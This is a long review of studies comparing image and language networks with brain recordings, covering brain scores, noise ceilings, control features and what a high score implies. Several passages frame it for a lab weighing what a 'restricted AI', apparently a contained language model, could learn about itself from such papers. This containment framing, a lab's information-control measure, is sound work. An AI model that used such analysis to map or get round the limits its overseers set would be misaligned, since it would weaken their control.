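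One paper reports a fall and the other a plateau. The plateau is probably the safer conclusion, because Gokce and Schrimpf controlled the training and later work found the same plateau in many more recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports it in all eight datasets tested, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of human brain measurement. Training the networks partly on brain data usually raised the scores moderately, but the largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the regression, which doesn't change the network.

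The controlled experiments also suggest that the likeness comes partly from architecture and not only from the task, since fully convolutional networks had fairly high brain scores before any training. Training on varied photographs improved the scores, most in IT and least in V1, but training on handwritten digits barely changed them. Roughly, convolution gives a network much of its resemblance to the early areas, and training supplies more of its resemblance to IT.

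The plateau may be partly due to what the recordings measure. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* used electrodes on people's scalps and found that more accurate networks predicted the signals worse. Early layers predicted them better than late ones, and the paper suggests that such signals mostly reflect how the brain separates a scene into parts. The monkeys in most benchmarks also just look at pictures, without doing a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with IT in two monkeys as they viewed 1,320 images passively and as they used the same images in a recognition task. The networks matched IT less well during the task.

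### Harder tests in 2026

Standard scores for predicting the visual cortex no longer distinguish networks very well. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) confirms that models with the same architecture and training images tend to score about equally well, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites evidence that models with very different architectures can too. Several other 2026 papers therefore try tests that a network with a good standard score might still fail.

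In *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues asked whether networks can handle an object at an unfamiliar size. They updated HMAX, an older brain-inspired model that had predicted IT no better than a model of V2 in the 2014 comparison. HMAX analyses an image at several scales and pools the results from neighbouring scales. They added trainable filters and more layers until it matched ordinary convolutional networks on ImageNet.

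They then trained models on images of one size and tested them on sizes spanning roughly a twofold range. The ordinary networks became much less accurate away from the training size, while HMAX's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers also showed the models a single example of an unfamiliar Korean character and tested whether the models could recognize it at another size. HMAX did about as well as people, and the ordinary networks did much worse.

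On the standard Brain-Score test for IT, HMAX and the ordinary networks did about equally well. Rodríguez and colleagues then fitted the regression on responses to objects at one size and used it to predict responses at other sizes. HMAX scored as well as before, but the ordinary networks scored much worse. The researchers also tested whether the models shared a known property of V4 neurons, which respond to the curvature of an outline relative to the object's size. On a measure where 0 means that a unit's preference does not change with size, HMAX scored 0.08 and two well-known convolutional networks scored 0.61 and 0.75. Some of HMAX's advantage may come from an extra training objective that rewarded similar activity at neighbouring scales, rather than from its architecture.

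Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, compared how a brain and a network respond to a change of picture, such as from a photograph of a teapot to one of a cat, instead of to single pictures. He predicted the change in brain activity, translated it into a change in network activations with a linear map, and measured how far it was from the change predicted directly for the network. He did the same in the other direction, then divided each average mismatch by the mismatch for shuffled pairs and took the mean of the two results. A score of 0 means the translated and predicted changes match exactly, and 1 means they match no better than shuffled pairs.

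Kamitani simulated a brain that represented five features of an object, one network that kept only its position, and another that kept only its size, angle and colour. Both networks scored 0.99 on a common similarity measure, but the new measure distinguished them. The position network scored 0.02 for changes of position and about 0.57 for the other changes, and the second network showed the reverse pattern.

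In a comparison of three image networks with real fMRI data from five people, the change from inanimate to animate matched best, with a score of 0.39 (lower is better). The next best kind of change scored 0.52. Changes of meaning matched best between deep layers and higher visual areas, while changes such as brightness matched best between shallow layers and early areas. This supports the account of stages from edges to objects, and the test doesn't depend on scoring pictures one at a time. The study is small, though, and Kamitani used other AI models to define the changes, so the choice of models affects which changes the test can detect.

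Unfamiliar kinds of pictures provide another hard test. Most large brain datasets use natural photographs, so a regression is usually trained and tested on similar pictures. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* instead provides scans of eight people looking at 284 artificial images. Chenggang Chen and colleagues changed the network's training data in *Real-World Unsupervised Models Generalize to Predict Brain Responses to Out-of-Distribution Stimuli*. A model trained only on video from cameras on infants' heads predicted how adults' brains respond to curated pictures of objects. Models trained without labels on real-world recordings predicted human visual and auditory cortex significantly better than models trained with labels, and the researchers attributed the advantage to the kind of data rather than its amount or the architecture.

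That result weakens the 2014 explanation, because the infant-video model predicted activity in the visual cortex without being trained to name objects. Training on object recognition seems to be one way to make a network resemble the visual cortex, but exposure to the everyday visual world may matter more.

Networks also seem to lack some of people's ability to make sense of incomplete pictures. When a drawing of a pan is broken into short, separate strokes, people can usually join them up and recognise the pan. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes this ability as well established in the primate brain. Psychologists call perceiving parts as a whole Gestalt processing, and Brain-Score has a benchmark for it. MIT Quest lists an August 2026 conference paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues on networks that do well on this benchmark. According to its title, these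 networks "do not support human-like Gestalt processing".

### What a reader could conclude about an image network

A restricted AI that has read all these papers could correctly expect an unfamiliar network trained to sort photographs to respond to edges in its early layers and to whole objects in its later ones. It could predict that a regression on a middle layer would predict neurons well in V4, and that one on a higher layer would do so in IT. It should also expect a version with ten times the training to be better at sorting photographs but hardly better at predicting neurons.

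The AI would be wrong to conclude that the network sees as people do. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists many differences: networks appear to rely on local features more than overall shape, perform poorly on slightly degraded images, and fail at judging whether two images are the same. The AI also shouldn't assume that units responding mainly to faces work like the face areas of the human brain. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) found that such preferences in networks differ from those in people in consistent ways.

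If the restricted AI is a language model, most of this is about a different kind of system. The finding most likely to apply to it is that training can organise a network's layers into stages nobody designed, since language models also have layers.

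## What language models predict in the language network

A restricted AI that reads scientific text is probably a language model, so papers about language come closer to describing it than papers about vision do. Neuroscientists broadly agree that language models' activations predict some of the activity in the language network. They disagree about why, and the AI would learn something different about systems like itself from each explanation.

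### The claim of nearly 100%

Before 2021, most researchers tested one or a few models on a single dataset, and the models explained at most 30% to 50% of the activity that a perfect model could predict. Schrimpf and colleagues compared their 43 models on three datasets: Pereira's sentences, recordings of people listening to five-minute stories, and electrode recordings of people reading sentences one word at a time.

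The simplest models, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. "Shot" has the same embedding whether it means a photograph or a drink. Recurrent networks process one word at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, the design behind GPT, combine information from many words at once, so their activations for "shot" depend on the words around it.

Transformers scored highest. GPT2-XL came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira's sentences and on the electrode recordings. It did much worse on the stories, which Schrimpf and colleagues suggested may require more long-range context than the models could use. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.63 between scores on Pereira's data and scores on the other two.

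Random splits of the data inflated the figure of nearly 100%. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) held out whole topics from Pereira's data instead, and the raw scores of trained models fell by half. One of their models still scored about 100% on this dataset because their estimates of the ceiling were also much lower, at 0.09 and 0.14 for the two sets of sentences instead of 0.32. But the same model scored only 19% on the 2021 stories and 4% on another set of recorded stories. A score near 100% on recordings as noisy as Pereira's is therefore weak evidence that a model captures what the language network does.

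Schrimpf and colleagues also found that the better a model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, the higher its brain score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was significant for both fMRI datasets but not for the electrode recordings. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting how long 180 people spent reading each word of a story, with a correlation of 0.67. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that evolution and learning had optimised the brain's language system to predict upcoming words, which helps it extract meaning.

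One result fits this conclusion less well. Before any training, with random weights, GPT2-XL still averaged about 51% across the three datasets, even though an untrained network can't predict the next word. The score wasn't just due to the large number of units, because random embeddings of the same size scored below 15%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues later found a likely reason. They built small untrained networks of several designs, and those that combined information across words scored higher than those that used only the last word. Even a simple average over the words helped. An untrained transformer already blends each word with its context, and this blending seems to account for a good part of the resemblance.

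### Does the brain guess the next word?

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for prediction in the timing of brain activity. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded activity. Separately, 50 people read the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ten words before it. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Words that were easier for people to guess also tended to be easier for GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79.

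The researchers then used each word's GloVe embedding to predict activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. The predictions were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, the activity beforehand matched the guess and the activity afterwards matched the word people heard.

Activity about 400 milliseconds after a word began also rose with the word's surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is. If a model gives a word the probability p, its surprisal in bits is

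surprisal = −log₂ p

At one point in the podcast, GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, so the word had a surprisal of only about 0.3 bits. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits.

When the researchers replaced the GloVe embeddings with GPT-2's activations, they could predict activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 they could not predict with GloVe. The advantage came from context. It disappeared when they averaged GPT-2's activations over every occurrence of a word, so that "monkey" had the same numbers throughout the story.

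Schrimpf and colleagues had compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides how well they predict words. For *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) instead trained 36 transformers on the same Dutch Wikipedia text and saved each at about 100 stages of training. The brain data came from 102 Dutch speakers, who read isolated sentences during fMRI and again during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond.

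The more accurately a network predicted words, the more accurately it predicted brain activity, and the two correlated at 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. Word-prediction accuracy mattered more than the network's size, design or amount of training. The raw brain scores were tiny, though. A middle layer of a typical transformer scored 0.048 for fMRI, against an estimated ceiling of 0.060. The fMRI score was highest for networks that predicted 32% of words correctly, and significantly lower for the most accurate networks, which predicted 46%.

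In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) tested whether the brain does more than predict the next word, using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. Language models' activations fit the recordings better when the researchers added predictions over longer timescales, so they proposed that the brain predicts several stretches of upcoming speech at once.

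Antonello's *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026) discusses experiments by Schönmann and colleagues suggesting that the activity before a word may have a simpler explanation in the regularity of language. For example, "salt and" often comes before "pepper", so when someone hears "salt and pepper", a regression can use the embedding of "pepper" to predict the brain's response to "salt and". The brain can then appear to represent "pepper" before the speaker has said it, even if the listener predicted nothing.

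Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing information about the previous word and by leaving out repeated word pairs, but a word also depends on words further back. GPT-2's wrong guesses don't rule it out either, because GPT-2 computes them from the words people have just heard. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) concludes that activity before a word during natural listening does not show that the brain activated the word in advance. The extra activity after a surprising word is stronger evidence of prediction, though it could mean only that unexpected words are harder to fit into a sentence.

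### Useful features without prediction

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that the representations within a language model that were best at predicting future words were worse models of the brain than others. If prediction were the reason for the resemblance between language models and the brain, those representations should have been the best models of the brain. Antonello and Huth argued that language models predict brain activity because they capture a wide variety of facts about language, which are useful for many purposes.

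*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) tested this idea layer by layer in six language models and three speech models. The brain data came from three people who listened to about 20 hours of stories during fMRI, and nine with electrodes on their brains who listened to a podcast.

Cheng and colleagues measured the richness of a layer's features by its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its activations vary. A point on a coiled wire has three coordinates, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1. Similarly, describing the patterns that real text produces in a layer with thousands of units may take far fewer numbers. They estimated the dimension of each language-model layer from 10,000 short pieces of ordinary text.

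Next-word prediction improved steadily from a language model's first layer to its last, but the brain score peaked between 40% and 70% of the way through. Intrinsic dimension usually peaked within one layer of that peak. Across all layers of the nine models, intrinsic dimension correlated with brain score at 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for electrode recordings.

Cheng and colleagues then put intrinsic dimension and surprisal into one statistical model to see which accounted for the brain scores. In the fMRI data, a one standard deviation increase in dimension was associated with a 0.63 standard deviation increase in brain score, while surprisal contributed nothing. In the electrode data, the figures were 0.97 for dimension and 0.26 for surprisal.

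High dimension alone does not cause a good fit. When the researchers gave words random features with a high intrinsic dimension, the correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04, whereas layers with a lower dimension in trained models exceeded 0.1, so what a model has learned must matter too. In language models, information about meaning was easiest to read out near the layers where dimension peaked. Training one of the speech models to predict fMRI recordings directly increased both the dimension of its activations and the information about meaning they contained.

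This explanation can also account for the results that seemed to favour prediction. To predict the next word well, a model first has to extract features of the text so far, such as its topic and who did what to whom. Models that predict better will tend to have better features, and so higher brain scores. The last layers then narrow those features down to a guess at the next word, which makes these layers less like the brain. The correlation between prediction and brain scores across models is therefore compatible with either explanation, but the comparison between layers favours abstraction.

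The abstraction account is vague. Intrinsic dimension measures how many ways activations vary but doesn't identify them, and almost any successful model could be said to have rich features. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to identify the features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most. One feature responded to descriptions of places, and another to informal talk about emotions and relationships.

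Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a powerful fMRI scanner. Lepori and colleagues predicted each voxel's response from surprisal and a small selection of features, about as accurately as they could from the model's ordinary activations. In a first test on selected groups of voxels, they needed about 18 of the 32,000 features for each voxel.

The results partly support both explanations. In the frontal part of the language network, surprisal alone did fairly well, and in one frontal area the features added nothing significant. In the temporal part, features that represent content substantially improved the predictions. Two other datasets, one of which used stories, showed the same pattern. The regressions relied disproportionately on the 128 most general features, which make up 0.4% of the total. The resemblance therefore seems to lie mostly in the broad organisation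 of a language model's activations. However, each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fMRI could easily miss a resemblance in the fine detail.

### Grammar first, reasoning later

AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that language models resemble the language network because both have learned the formal rules of language. They used eight sizes of a model called Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. They scored 34 copies of each size, from the untrained model to the one that had processed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

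The researchers compared the brain scores with the models' formal competence, which is knowledge of linguistic rules, and their functional competence, which is the ability to use language to deal with the world. One test of formal competence contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", only one sentence is acceptable, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence a higher probability. The researchers measured functional competence with six tests of world knowledge and of social, physical and commonsense reasoning.

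Brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at about 8 billion, and then levelled off. Formal competence also levelled off early, while functional competence kept improving. Formal competence therefore predicted the brain score over the course of training significantly better than functional competence did. Untrained models scored slightly above chance on the brain recordings and the formal tests, but at chance on the functional tests.

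This is good evidence that the brain score does not depend on most of what a model learns late in training. It is weaker evidence that grammar is responsible, because anything else a model learns early would follow a similar curve. The researchers also checked a second model family, with checkpoints from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Its brain and formal scores stayed roughly level, as they expected. But its functional scores improved only a little, so this check could not clearly distinguish between the explanations.

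*Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, the overview of a journal's special issue, describes how Kauf and colleagues systematically altered the sentences that people had read in the scanner to find out which properties linked the models to the brain. They concluded that word meanings contributed more than syntax. The disagreement about syntax may be smaller than it looks, since a model has to learn much about what words mean while it learns how they combine.

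AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that models' word predictions diverge from people's later in training. Early in training, models increasingly assigned low probability to the words on which people slowed down. After about 2 billion tokens, the link between this match and the brain score began to weaken, and in larger models it eventually reversed. By the end of training, language models predict words better than people do, so the probabilities they assign become a poorer guide to which words people find difficult.

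### Whether larger models fit better

Many of the published results come from small models, and the evidence on how they apply to large ones is mixed. *Scale matters* compares models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters on electrode recordings of people listening to a 30-minute story. Brain scores rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in model size, though the paper describes a plateau among the largest models. In the peer reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer thought the results looked more like a decline after 13 billion parameters.

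The paper's explanation resembles that of Cheng and colleagues. Larger models build their abstract features in about as many layers as smaller ones, which leaves more layers for predicting words. Those layers may become less and less like the brain.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size when they selected the same number of units from every model. They chose the units with the same kind of test neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person. Average scores fell slightly from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. A larger model normally gives the regression more units to choose from, which may explain some of its advantage in other studies. But *Scale matters* also reports an advantage for larger models after reducing every model's activations to the same kind of compact summary, so the number of units is probably not the whole explanation. The kind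 of recording and the choice of electrodes could matter too.

### Reasoning and the rest of the brain

If AlKhamissi and colleagues are right, the lab has some reason to worry less about these papers. A safety team would most want to keep the AI from learning how systems like it reason, plan and model people. The resemblance to the language network is weakest for these abilities, since they keep improving long after the brain score stops rising. A language model would therefore learn little about how language models reason from a paper that explains the score by grammar or word meaning.

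Reasoning happens largely outside the language network. People with damage to their language areas can lose much of their language and still reason, do arithmetic and understand what others are thinking. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected functional competence to track activity in the multiple-demand network, a different set of areas that is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. They did not test this because the sentences in the public datasets do not engage those areas reliably enough.

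Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since looked outside the language network in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They turned each of three language models into six "experts", for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, by either instructing the model to focus on the topic or training it further on text about it. They used each expert's activations to predict fMRI recordings of 62 people who had listened to stories or read sentences. For each set of brain areas that earlier research had linked to one of the topics, they ranked the six experts by how well they predicted the recordings.

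On average, the experts ranked above chance in their own areas in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. Models trained to write in styles such as pirate English differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, but did not show this pattern. Instructing a model worked about as well as training it further. Because an instruction doesn't change a model's weights, the researchers concluded that models trained only on text already contain some of this structure.

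The effect is small. With all 62 participants combined, the average expert ranked between 0.17 and 0.49 places above chance, out of a possible 2.5, and its advantage in correlation was about 0.001. Whole-brain accuracy hardly changed. The participants were following stories and sentences, so the results concern activity in reasoning areas during ordinary comprehension and do not show that a model solves problems as people do.

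Two other findings extend the resemblance beyond language. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used brain recordings from 17 people who saw each of 180 concepts in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and with a picture. Some areas responded consistently to a concept in all three forms. Language models predicted activity in these areas better than in less consistent ones, even where the areas responded only weakly to language.

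Lepori and colleagues found a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people, including their relationships and actions. In five of the eight participants, 80% of the voxels with this pattern lay in a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people's minds. The pattern was not clear in the other three participants. The researchers did not run a separate test to locate that region in each participant.

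So the lab cannot assume that every paper comparing language models with brains is about grammar. A language model that read the paper by Sourati and colleagues could learn that models trained only on text represent some of what the brain's social and reasoning areas respond to, and that a short instruction can elicit these representations. It would not learn the steps such a model takes from a question to an answer, because a correlation with brain activity does not describe them.

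## Whether a high score means that brain and network compute alike

The restricted AI might read that people with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic. If the AI is a language model, it learns something true about itself from this only if its own arithmetic is also separate from its language processing. The same goes for any other fact about brains. Brain scores are the main reason to think that such facts might apply to networks, so the lab needs to know what a high score implies.

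### Three claims a score might support

The weakest claim is that the same information is present in both systems. If a regression can predict the brain's responses from a network's activations, then some of the information that shapes those responses, such as whether a sentence is about animals, must also be in the activations. A stronger claim is that both systems treat the same stimuli as similar to one another, which representational similarity analysis tests. The strongest claim, which neither method tests directly, is that both carry out the same steps between a stimulus and a response.

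*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that good predictions do not imply similar mechanisms, using an example from Guest and Martin. A digital clock perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands, although one contains a circuit and the other gears.

The strongest claim is especially hard to check for language. Neuroscientists know the rough order of the visual areas, so they can at least check whether a network's layers follow it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody knows the stages of language processing well enough to make that comparison. Researchers also have no agreed criterion for telling a real match of mechanisms from a superficial correlation.

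### Why a regression can succeed when no units match

A simple example has a network with two units, a patch of brain with two voxels, and four short sentences. Unit 1 is positive for sentences about animals and negative for sentences about instruments. Unit 2 is positive for sentences in the past tense and negative for sentences in the present.

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
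|---|---|---|---|---|
| The otter swam | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The otter swims | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| The cello played | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The cello plays | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Voxel 1 is the sum of the two units, and voxel 2 is unit 2 minus unit 1. A regression will find these weights and predict both voxels perfectly. Yet neither voxel behaves like either unit or stands for "animal" or "past tense", and the correlation between any unit and any voxel is only 0.71 or −0.71.

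Comparing similarities doesn't reveal the mismatch either. If we plot the four sentences with the two units as axes, they form a square. With the voxels as axes, they form the same square, turned by 45 degrees and enlarged. Every distance between two sentences grows by the same factor of 1.41, so a similarity analysis that uses these distances will show perfect agreement.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used rotation to test whether individual units matter. They took 12 language models from six families and the fMRI recordings of people reading Pereira's sentences. For each voxel, they found the one unit that correlated with it most strongly on some of the passages, then measured the correlation on passages they had held out. They then rotated the activations at random, which mixes the units but preserves every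 distance between sentences, and repeated the test. If a network's units were an arbitrary choice of axes, the rotation would make no difference.

Rotating the activations lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 on the 384 sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 on the 243, and the correlation fell for all 12 models on both sets. The units of a language model therefore resemble voxels slightly more than random mixtures of those units do. Plain ridge regression could not have shown this, because its predictions stay the same when the activations are rotated.

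The correlations are tiny, however. At a correlation of 0.065, the best-matching unit explains about 0.4% of a voxel's variance, and at 0.071 it explains about 0.5%. Noise in the recordings explains some of the weakness, although de Varda and colleagues kept only the most reliable fifth of their language voxels. They also found a rotation of the network's axes that matched the voxels better than the original units did.

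A poor match between units does not prove that two systems work differently. When de Varda and colleagues compared language models with each other, the average correlation between matched units was only 0.27. It was 0.30 for two models with the same design but different random starting weights. If even models with the same design match this weakly, comparing single units can't settle much about whether a network and a brain compute alike.

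### What simpler predictors can explain

A high score may also have a mundane explanation, so researchers test control features, which are simple or scrambled predictors that a real effect must beat. One is word rate, the number of words a person hears or reads per scan, because more words may produce more brain activity whatever they mean. Another is sentence position, which records whether a sentence comes first or last in its passage. Shuffled activations keep the network's numbers but break their link with the text, for example by shifting them in time. Researchers also score an untrained network to see how much of the resemblance arises without learning.

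Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of GPT2-XL's success such features could account for. Suppose a network alone explains 4% of the variance in the recordings, these control features alone explain 3.6%, and both together explain 4.4%. The network then adds 0.8 percentage points to what the features explain. That is a fifth of its 4%, so the features account for the other 80% of its success.

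The untrained version of GPT2-XL had scored highly, which suggested that the transformer design is itself brain-like. But when whole passages of Pereira's data were held out for testing, sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the variance in brain activity that the model explained in the 384-sentence set, and 100% in the 243-sentence set. The model added nothing significant to these two features in any voxel.

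This is partly because they added up the activations over each sentence's words. Even with random weights, each word contributes a slightly positive amount on average, so the total grows with the length of the sentence. GPT2-XL also receives each word's position in the text, so sentences at the same point in different passages have similar activations. AlKhamissi and colleagues had attributed the scores of untrained networks to how the networks combine words with their context. At least for GPT2-XL on these recordings, sentence length and position are enough to explain the untrained network's score.

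The trained network's score was harder to account for. Feghhi and colleagues added more informative predictors one at a time: a fixed embedding for each word, then embeddings that distinguish the senses of a word such as "mouse", then a representation of the sentence's grammatical structure.

| Predictors, added in turn | Share of GPT2-XL's success, 384 sentences | Share, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
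| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Fixed word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Some rows of the table should worry a neuroscientist more than others. If length and position account for a score, the resemblance has little to do with language. If fixed word embeddings account for it, the network and the brain do share something, because those embeddings carry information about meaning. But what they share is mostly what the words mean, and much less what the network does with them in context. All the rows also divide up a small total, since GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in these recordings.

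In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, the same team, tested 45 models on the three datasets from the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, holding out whole passages, sentences or stories. Position, word rate and, for Pereira's data, fixed word embeddings accounted for over 85% of GPT2-XL's success on Pereira's sentences, over 80% on the electrode recordings and nearly all of it on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these controls significantly improved the predictions in only 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. The main results held for three other language models.

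Hadidi and colleagues also rechecked the finding that models which predict the next word better have higher brain scores. With proper splits, the correlation was significant only when they included the two models with fixed embeddings, which predict poorly and have low brain scores. Among the 34 models that use context, the correlation disappeared. This removes one of the main arguments that the brain and the models have the same objective, though only for these three datasets. They note that studies with longer stories and more data often find the correlation.

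Controls can also remove real effects. In the electrode recordings, activity rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence. A predictor that contains only word position will capture this rise, so the analysis will treat an effect of comprehension as a nuisance. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of position and comprehension in these recordings.

An experiment that changed the networks themselves gives some reason to think that the shared part matters. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models got worse at linguistic tests, especially of meaning and syntax. The paper concludes that language models must resemble the brain to be linguistically competent. A more cautious reading is that the training removed information about meaning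 and syntax, which any system needs for such tests, whatever steps it uses. That would support the claim that brain and network share information, but not the claim that they share steps.

### A reanalysis in which every comparison failed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sweeping negative result, using a set of tests called L-PACT. A network's activations must predict brain recordings better than simple baselines and the best of several scrambled controls. They must also relate to the different recording sites in the same pattern as brain activity does. Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, must worsen the predictions matched to that information more than it worsens the others. The network's score must also come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings. In all 146 comparisons that combined these tests, controls explained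 the result.

Only 35 of Jia's 414 comparisons that tested prediction had a positive raw score, meaning that the network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. The result therefore doesn't refute the whole field, because it provides little evidence about datasets on which networks score well.

Jia checked whether the tests could detect a real resemblance by putting one brain recording in the network's place. In the Brain Treebank, a set of electrode recordings, one run passed as a model of another in all nine summaries. In recordings of nine people listening to a podcast, one person's brain failed as a model of another's, with an average advantage over shuffled data of 0.023 and an interval that included zero. Since a human brain didn't pass the test on the podcast data, a language model's failure there is uninformative.

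In *A low-rank space captures linear alignment between LLM and human neural activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used language models to predict activity in the same podcast recordings. At some electrodes, the models predicted the actual recordings significantly better than time-shifted ones. Jia's analysis therefore probably missed some signal. It was also narrow, since 134 of the 146 comparisons came from one set of MEG recordings and the largest of the six models had 1.7 billion parameters.

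L-PACT still warns against relying on simple baselines alone. The network beat them in 196 comparisons, which a less careful researcher might have reported as successes, but a scrambled control did at least as well each time. Jia acknowledges that such strict controls can capture real language-related signal.

### What the shared part consists of

If a regression uses only a small part of a network's activations, a high score gives little evidence about the rest. Paris and Finn measured how small that part is with reduced-rank regression, which limits the number of directions the predictions can use. A direction is a weighted mixture of units, like the sum of two units in the example of the otter and the cello. Paris and Finn raised the number of directions until the predictions stopped improving.

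Between 1% and 3% of a layer's dimensions were enough to predict the recordings as well as the whole layer did. For GPT2-XL, with 1,600 units in a layer, that would be about 16 to 48 directions. The researchers generally needed hundreds when they instead used the directions in which the activations varied most. Directions learned from some participants also worked for a participant they had left out and, to a lesser extent, for other datasets, so they reflect more than one person's noise.

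The 97% of a language model that the regression doesn't need may still have counterparts in the brain. Noisy recordings from a limited number of sites can reveal only so many patterns, and a better instrument might reveal more. But a brain score cannot support claims about those parts of the network.

In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) asked what the shared information is about. They used language models other than the one under study to rate each content word in a set of stories, in context, on 65 properties, such as whether it involves a face, motion, harm or social contact. Earlier tests had compared such ratings with people's. The researchers then predicted the fMRI responses of seven listeners from these properties and from the activations of LLaMA2-7B, the model under study, which has about 7 billion parameters.

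The model alone explained 3.9% of the variance, the properties 2.8%, and both together 3.9%. The part they share is the sum of the separate figures minus the joint one:

0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028

This is 71% of what the language model explained, so most of its success on these stories overlaps with properties that a person could name. In most areas, the overlap was larger for concrete properties than for abstract ones. The study covers one layer of one model. The model's input included far more of the preceding text than the property ratings took into account, and some of the remaining 29% may come from that extra context.

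Several of the properties concern people, but the resemblance may be weakest for those. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that the parts of brain responses to stories that language models failed to explain mostly involved social and emotional understanding and common sense about the physical world. Training GPT2-XL further on these subjects improved its predictions of those responses. The model had apparently lacked some of what the brain represents about people, though the evidence comes only from narrative stories.

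If the shared part is mostly word meaning, it should not depend much on which language people speak or which layer researchers choose. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* tested this with 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity in much the same brain areas in all three groups. These areas hardly changed from layer to layer, so there was little sign that successive layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain. Activations that depend on context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word embeddings, although they did predict some activity that the embeddings could not.

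The study also found that neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension followed the rise and fall of the brain score across layers. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' finding that dimension tracked the score closely. The two studies used different models and recordings, and the cross-lingual study averaged brain activity within 416 large regions, which could blur differences between layers. The link between dimension and the score therefore seems unsettled. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which used the same recordings as the cross-lingual study, found that the score did not rise systematically with size across six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. A model's capacity therefore doesn't seem to drive the score in that range.

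### Testing the steps in vision

To test whether two systems take the same steps, researchers can change one feature of the stimulus and see whether both react alike. Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons of networks with the visual system rarely do this. A benchmark such as Brain-Score gives a network one number, averaged over pictures that differ in shape, colour, size and texture, so nobody can tell which of these differences produced the match.

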